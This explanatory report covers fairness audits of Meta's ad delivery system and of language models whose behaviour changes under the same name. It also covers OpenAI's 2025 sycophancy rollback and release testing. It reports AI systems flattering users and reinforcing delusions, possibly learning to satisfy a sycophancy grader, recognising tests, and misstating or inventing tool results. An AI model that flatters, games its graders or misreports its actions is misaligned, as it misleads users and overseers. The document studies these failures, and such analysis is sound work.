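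Sampling adds another source of error. Meta estimates the eligible audience from about 6,000 users per ad, and Guidehouse treated 385 as enough for a representative sample. With 385 users, an estimated share has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit. With 4,500, the usual minimum, the margin is about 1.5 points. In an artificial test for the second report, coverage for race at the 5 per cent limit was 39.2 per cent when calculated from the whole audience and 43.6 per cent from Meta's samples. Sampling can therefore make compliance look better, although the effect may be larger or smaller for real ads.

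### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing ad, Meta supplied the total impressions by group. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its results matched Meta's published figures every time, to within 0.0 percentage points. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but it would not have revealed an error in the underlying counts.

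Guidehouse tested Meta's process on artificial data because it did not have the individual records from the reporting periods. While investigating the test results for the third report, Meta found a fault that had made some audience samples too small. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10 per cent of samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated how far this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024.

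The fourth report found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because advertisers had also given them another label, such as credit. VRS had still run on these ads, and Meta met the targets when Guidehouse included them.

Imana and colleagues criticise the review because Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no data on advertisers' costs. The settlement allowed Guidehouse to request anything it considered necessary to verify the targets, with the court settling disputes, but the targets do not cover costs. Imana and colleagues also write that Meta did not share its privacy noise settings with Guidehouse, whereas Guidehouse notes that the January 2023 agreement on the targets defines those settings.

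### An external test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label, which switches VRS on, and once without it. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter list, which records race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers chose Black people from some media regions and White people from others. The two copies of an ad went to separate audiences so that the copies would not compete with each other. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers tested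 six ads for two attributes, three times each, which made 36 pairs.

Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS. VRS may therefore contribute less to the high coverage for sex than to the high coverage for race, though the ads in these pairs were not housing ads.

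One step in the method is partly circular. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS, and those ads will lie close to their own average. A separate check makes the result more convincing. Meta matched more of the White people than of the Black people on the uploaded lists to accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43 per cent Black, close to the estimate of 42 per cent.

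However, with VRS the ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 per cent more. Six of the pairs used the hair product ad, which, without VRS, Meta showed mostly to Black women. In four of these pairs, both groups saw the ad less often with VRS. The researchers call this levelling down, because it makes groups more equal by giving the better-served group less without helping the other. The housing label could also affect delivery in ways unrelated to VRS, so VRS may not account for all of the extra cost.

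Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where it had no court-supervised targets to meet, but the results were worse than for housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, much closer to the 60 to 65 per cent without VRS, and the variance stayed above 10 per cent. This test used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that having a target mattered more than having the system installed.

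### Meeting the target without reaching more people

The settlement counts impressions, but the people harmed are those who never see the ad. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give equal impressions. Here is a less extreme invented example, in which men and women each have half the eligible impressions:

| Delivery of the same ad | Men reached | Women reached | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Variance |
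|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Show it to more women and fewer men | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Show it to the same women more often | 600 | 400 | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Show it to fewer people of both sexes | 380 | 380 | 380 | 380 | 0% |

The last three rows all count as complete success, but only the first of the three lets more women see the ad. The last leaves women worse off than no correction. In January 2023 the Justice Department concluded that VRS would substantially reduce variances, and the external test supports that for race. But a reduction in variance does not show that more people learned about a home. Counting the people reached would be better evidence of that, though it would not show whether anyone was able to rent or buy one.

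Coverage has a similar problem, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues used public data on about 33,000 political ads to calculate that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving 79 per cent of all impressions uncorrected, if it exempted the largest 19 per cent of ads. They offer no evidence that Meta does this. In all five of Guidehouse's reports, coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, but the 1,000-impression threshold is too low to show coverage for the very largest ads. Separate targets for small, medium and large campaigns would prevent Meta from concentrating exemptions among the largest ads.

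Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an audience by splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They compared the combined result with a single VRS campaign. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, the researchers present this as evidence that better designs exist rather than as a finished replacement for VRS.

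Advertisers could not do this themselves for housing ads, because the settlement bars them from targeting by race or sex. Meta could do it for them, but it would have to assign each user to a racial group when choosing whom to show an ad. The original lawsuit had accused Meta of deliberately classifying users by protected attributes, and VRS avoids this by using race only in aggregate measurements. Some of the extra cost of VRS may therefore come from correcting for race without using any individual's race. A requirement that total reach must not fall would avoid the need to classify individual users, and Meta could absorb part of the cost instead of passing it to advertisers.

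## Language models that change under the same name

Meta controlled the system whose fairness it had to report on. An organisation that uses a commercial language model, a system such as ChatGPT that generates text in reply to a written prompt, usually does not control the model. It sends prompts to the provider through an application programming interface (API) and specifies a model by name. The provider decides which version runs under that name, so the model can change even when the organisation changes nothing.

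In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months to examine how long its results stay accurate for a language model that changes under the same name.

### How the audit worked

Each prompt was an instruction for a model to act as a venture capitalist, consider a short startup pitch, and reply with a decision and an amount in euros. The basic pitch was for an AI language-learning tool. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

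Facchini used 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origin groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Pairing each name with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology) produced 216 founders. Each model judged each founder 25 times, so auditing one model once took 5,400 API calls.

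| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Anthropic added in the second round. The main measure was the elite premium, the average amount for founders from elite universities minus the average for other founders, counting a refusal as zero. Dividing such a difference by the standard deviation of the amounts gives Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. University is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair. The premium was a convenient test case because it was large and appeared in every model.

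### The one model that kept its name

Facchini could repeat the audit on only one of the first four models, GPT-4.1. OpenAI still offered it under its dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but will shut it down in January 2027. In May 2026 the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used, and Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June.

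The table shows some of the nine effects that Facchini tracked in GPT-4.1, as values of Cohen's d.

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

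The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and a joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005. The prompts were identical, so their wording cannot explain the change.

The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. The fall in the elite premium is significant if all 5,400 replies are treated as independent, but they concern only 36 names, and other names might have given different results. After Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine effects, none of the individual changes was significant. The smallest change the audit could reliably detect was 0.18 for the elite effect and 0.26 to 0.35 for the effects of origin, so it was least sensitive to changes involving origin, a protected attribute. Detecting smaller changes would require more names, since more calls would add little.

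The 2025 replies also carried no record of which model had produced them. Facchini relies on the saved code, which requested GPT-4.1.

### How the successors compared

| Provider | Elite premium, first model | Elite premium, successor | Cohen's d, first model | Cohen's d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
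| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

All four successors favoured elite universities, and each differed from its predecessor in the overall pattern of effects. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. The other pairs ran a year apart, so their differences may also reflect changes in how the providers ran their models.

Whether each premium rose or fell depends on the measure. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled when measured by d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros, while d fell slightly. Neither change in euros was significant after correction for multiple tests.

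The preference took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the average amount given to funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds.

In the last round, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, from logistics software to second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one narrowly missed the cut-off. On the outcome Facchini had chosen in advance, the premium was also significant in 33 combinations, though the set of exceptions was different. The first audit therefore predicted the direction of the preference in later models well but its size poorly.

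### How far the results generalise

This is one invented task, with pitches of about 65 words that gave no facts about the founder beyond a name, pronouns and a university. A model may give the university less weight when an application also describes work experience or revenue. Facchini also did not check whether readers or the models associate the names with the intended groups.

Only GPT-4.1 can be compared over a full year under one name, and Facchini repeated each 2026 audit only once. Those repeats make the €4,000 change in GPT-4.1's elite premium over the year harder to interpret. Between September and October, the premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose by about €34,000, from €36,709 to roughly €71,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's d fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although that change was not significant across names. Two measurements per model are too few to distinguish a lasting change from day-to-day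 variation.

Facchini collected the first two rounds of data before developing the study's theory, which holds that a bias persists across models while the evidence for it expires. Those rounds are consistent with the theory but do not test it independently.

### What can change behind a name

Facchini separates two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs, for example with new hardware, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this openly on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights (the numbers that training produces). In product drift, the name starts to refer to a different model or stops working. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

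A user who sees only the replies cannot tell which kind has occurred. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Such a change could explain the shift in GPT-4.1, but no document records one between the two audits.

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of five providers and Together AI to see how much warning they give before retiring a model.

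| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement yet among the audited models |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | none | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

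OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and they cover only retirement, so they do not protect against version drift. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

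The best-known early evidence of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers identified correctly | 84% | 51% | 50% | 76% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
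| Code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The code results show how much can depend on format. GPT-4's code had improved by the June version, but that version put formatting marks around the code, so a program that ran the reply directly would have failed.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers. The article argued that both versions of GPT-4 were guessing, because when it added 500 composite numbers to the test, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

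Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84 per cent. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The article used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About 95 per cent of composites in that range have a factor below 30, and the March version could apparently handle these easy cases. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

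The objection corrects the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less for a fairness audit, because applicants receive the decision the model returns, even if a different prompt could have produced another one.

### How much versions differ

An organisation that moves to a newer model often keeps its old prompt and threshold. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review the same scientific papers and score them from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share with a score of 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower under Claude Opus 5.5 than under Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. On 60 papers, the share differed by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. Running the same version twice moved at most five papers across the boundary between 2 and 3.

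Guo then told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of papers. On a smaller sample, the older version still placed 92 per cent on the accept side and the newer one 12 per cent. The order of the papers was more stable. In another sample of 57, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. The hospital models in the VA studies similarly continued to rank patients well even after their predicted risks had drifted.

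The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, but in no consistent direction, so a user cannot correct for an upgrade with a standard adjustment. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), an update can raise average accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong, and no single signal predicts which ones.

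Results also depend on the prompt, so an audit describes a model together with a prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted judgements that an older model got right and its successor got wrong. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, these made up 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a new model gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, and rewording the prompt only partly restored the differences in scores.

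All these comparisons involve models with different names. Evidence of change under one name is rarer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, seven weeks apart. One measure of bias, the effect of option order, fell by about half, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point at newer versions. The model's behaviour reversed between the two tests.

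Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the ordinary chat website. The results of an audit through one may not apply to the other, even on the same day.

### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

A user can test whether a model has changed, without the provider's help, by sending a fixed set of prompts, collecting several replies to each, and repeating this later. A language model's replies are partly random, so the two batches will differ even if the model hasn't changed. The user therefore needs a two-sample test to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

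Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. They measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of one). The test statistic is

average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

Suppose two replies from the same batch match in 20 positions on average, and two from different batches match in 17. The statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. As in the hospital tests, the model has probably changed if fewer than 5 per cent of random shuffles give a value that large.

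With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77 per cent against changes such as compressing a model to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text, so it would miss roughly one such change in four. It was much less likely to detect a small reduction in numerical precision. Each audit cost less than $1. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services offering Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the models Meta had released.

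Cheaper tests use only the first token of each reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first tokens. They average these over several requests and compare the averages over time. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace return these probabilities.

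Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how often lower-scoring tokens appear. The odds between two tokens are

exp((score of token 1 − score of token 2) / T).

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for the highest score each appear half the time. If an update moves their scores apart by 0.05, the odds become 148 to 1 and one token almost disappears. The user finds prompts with such ties by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Each later check takes three replies to each of five tied prompts. If nothing has changed, a tied prompt gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five do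 so in only about one check in 1,000.

The table gives the cost of sampling hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

| What the user compares | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole replies to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
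| First tokens of five nearly tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from a later version of the benchmark, so it is only roughly comparable. Both versions include very small changes, which explains why comparing whole replies looks worse here than in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The designers of the two cheapest tests also built the benchmark.

### How often models change in practice

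The 2025 study tracked 189 services for several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At a steady rate, a service would have a 58 per cent chance of changing at least once in the year after an audit. The rate varied widely between companies. The study found no suspected changes in 19 OpenAI services, but this is only weak evidence against Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the tracking of those services totalled just 6.9 years and ended months before Facchini's second audit. Finding no changes in 6.9 years is compatible with a rate of about 0.43 a year, which would give a 35 per cent chance of at least one change in a year.

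The 2026 study used the nearly tied prompts and found lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Most suspected changes have no such confirmation. The researchers contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. OpenAI, by contrast, published an account of its GPT-4o update (see the next section).

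*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, so a detected change does not necessarily mean that a company has substituted a cheaper model. These tests can show that an audit may be out of date, but they do not measure fairness and cannot show whether the treatment of any group has changed.

### When to repeat an audit

New York City accepts a bias audit for up to a year (see the section on legal duties), which is longer than any notice period Facchini found. Facchini proposes repeating an audit whenever the model changes and requiring every reply to be labelled with the model version that produced it. Such a label would have revealed Google's redirect, but it would not catch all drift, since Claude Fable 5.1 gave different results in September and October under the same label.

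An organisation could fill part of that gap with a test of the kind described above, collecting 15 one-token replies a day and running the full 5,400-call audit only when the replies change. It would still need to schedule some audits, because a test on first tokens can miss a change that appears later in a reply.

Facchini also suggests auditing several generations of models together, since the preference for elite universities appeared in nearly all of them. Such an audit could give lasting evidence about the direction of a bias, but it would not be enough for a rule that sets a numerical limit, because the size of the preference differed so much between models.

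A repeated audit also needs to measure how much its results vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing a model with itself, then stating the smallest change the audit can detect and how large a change it could have missed. Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 show why the last figure is useful, because they rule out a change of 0.20 or more in d for elite universities and female founders, but not for French, Han Chinese or Kurdish names.

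The auditor should also record the model's settings. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, up to three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before replying, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A provider that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that an earlier audit could not have found.

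If an organisation downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the provider cannot change it. The organisation then has to maintain the model itself, and its audit can still go out of date when the applicants change.

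## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who notice that a language model has changed can rarely find out why. One exception is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A shorter account published three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

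### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
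| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Engineers can change it in minutes, but it affects behaviour less than training does, so changing it served as a stopgap.

Users noticed the problem before OpenAI acknowledged it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal that the idea had potential. The *New York Times* investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, also found earlier warning signs. In March, people had begun emailing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had.

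The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, and Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Going back further would have undone recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases span months, so a version that was live for a few days cannot explain them all.

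### The checks before release

Each major update to GPT-4o combined many small changes that engineers had first tested separately. OpenAI then ran four kinds of checks on the combined model.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus replies about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
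| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after long use | Some experts felt that something was slightly off |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small share of real users got the new version | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but the release process did not yet include their work. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

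The A/B tests came closest to real use, but they measured whether people liked the replies. People often like flattery, so a high score could mean that the model had become more helpful or more flattering. The results were also averages, which can hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

According to OpenAI, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If this is right, OpenAI had identified the problem before release but had not measured it.

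OpenAI's managers acted on the good scores rather than the impressions of a few colleagues. Users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back each day, which had become an important measure of success at the company. Only safety problems could formally block a release, so concerns about the model's personality carried little weight.

### How users' ratings entered the training

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further by having it write replies and scoring them. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. One might measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe. The training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the model's resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

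The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published its weights, but an invented example shows how an added signal can reverse the outcome without any change in the original one. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of a primary signal and users' ratings:

| | Primary signal | Users' ratings | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
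|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The training can turn this small difference into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the original model. In its ideal solution,

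new odds of a flattering reply = old odds × exp(β × (reward for flattery − reward for candour)),

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original model flatters in 20 per cent of replies, which is odds of 0.25, and β is 20. With the first set of weights the reward difference is −0.14, and the model flatters in about 1.5 per cent of replies. With the second it is +0.04, and the model flatters in about 36 per cent.

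The thumbs data therefore influenced both the training and the A/B test. If the model had learned to earn approval by flattering people, the test would have recorded this as an improvement, so the good result from live users was much weaker confirmation than it appeared.

### How firmly OpenAI traced the cause

In its first account, OpenAI stated as fact that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

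Neither account reports an experiment that separates these causes. The most direct experiment would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions' sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was. Rolling back to the older version shows at most that something in the update was responsible.

Evidence from other systems makes the explanation plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) experimentally varied the weight on a signal that predicted whether users would react to a message with a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent without the signal to 2.0 per cent with a moderate weight and 2.8 per cent with a high one, because affectionate farewells had often earned hearts. However, the experiment measured farewells rather than agreement with users.

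*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives reasons why models that predict users' thumbs-up make poor training targets. People tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They often skip it when the model asks a useful clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score a reply by the type of conversation instead of the reply's quality. After training directly on such signals failed, the developers used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

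A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial fault to its cause, with better evidence. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared replies to the same training task with and without the creatures. The reward signal for that personality scored the replies with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. Comparing flattering and candid replies in the same way would show whether the thumbs signal favoured flattery.

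Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a comparable failure at another developer. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- a lower default for how long the model reasons before it replies
- a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions
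- a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies

Anthropic's changes, like OpenAI's, had passed the company's tests. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the new line. One result picked out of several could be chance, but that is less likely because the drop appeared in both models.

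The type of change also affects detection and tracing. Users noticed the sycophancy within a weekend, while Anthropic spent weeks separating real complaints from the usual variation in feedback, partly because its three changes affected different users at different times. Removing a line from a prompt is quick and easy, whereas removing a reward signal requires new training. Analysts who have individual predictions and outcomes can use formal attribution methods instead (see the next section).

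### Changes to the release process and later measurements

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating false information) as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

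Commercial pressure to please users remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI also uses users' reactions to find conversations worth inspecting. AI models search past conversations for places where a user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused it. The company does not use mood as a training target, which avoids rewarding flattery. However, the search may miss sycophancy, since a flattered user's mood may well improve.

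The newer model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first published measurements of the change in sycophancy. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, a reduction of 64 per cent. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The development test therefore predicted the improvement in use well. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the later measurements, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader, and both kinds of test could overstate the improvement.

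### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

A fixed test can only cover problems and situations that its designers anticipated. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to use real conversations instead:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
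2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The forecast is the share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real replies from the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

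The method also reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

For disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, the researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the usual tests did so in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses involved extremist content, where no model failed those tests, so they could not predict a change.

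Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table shows several forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
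| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been closer. Over all 20 categories, simulation beat that assumption in 11, and its average score was no better. It did better when rates changed, beating the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

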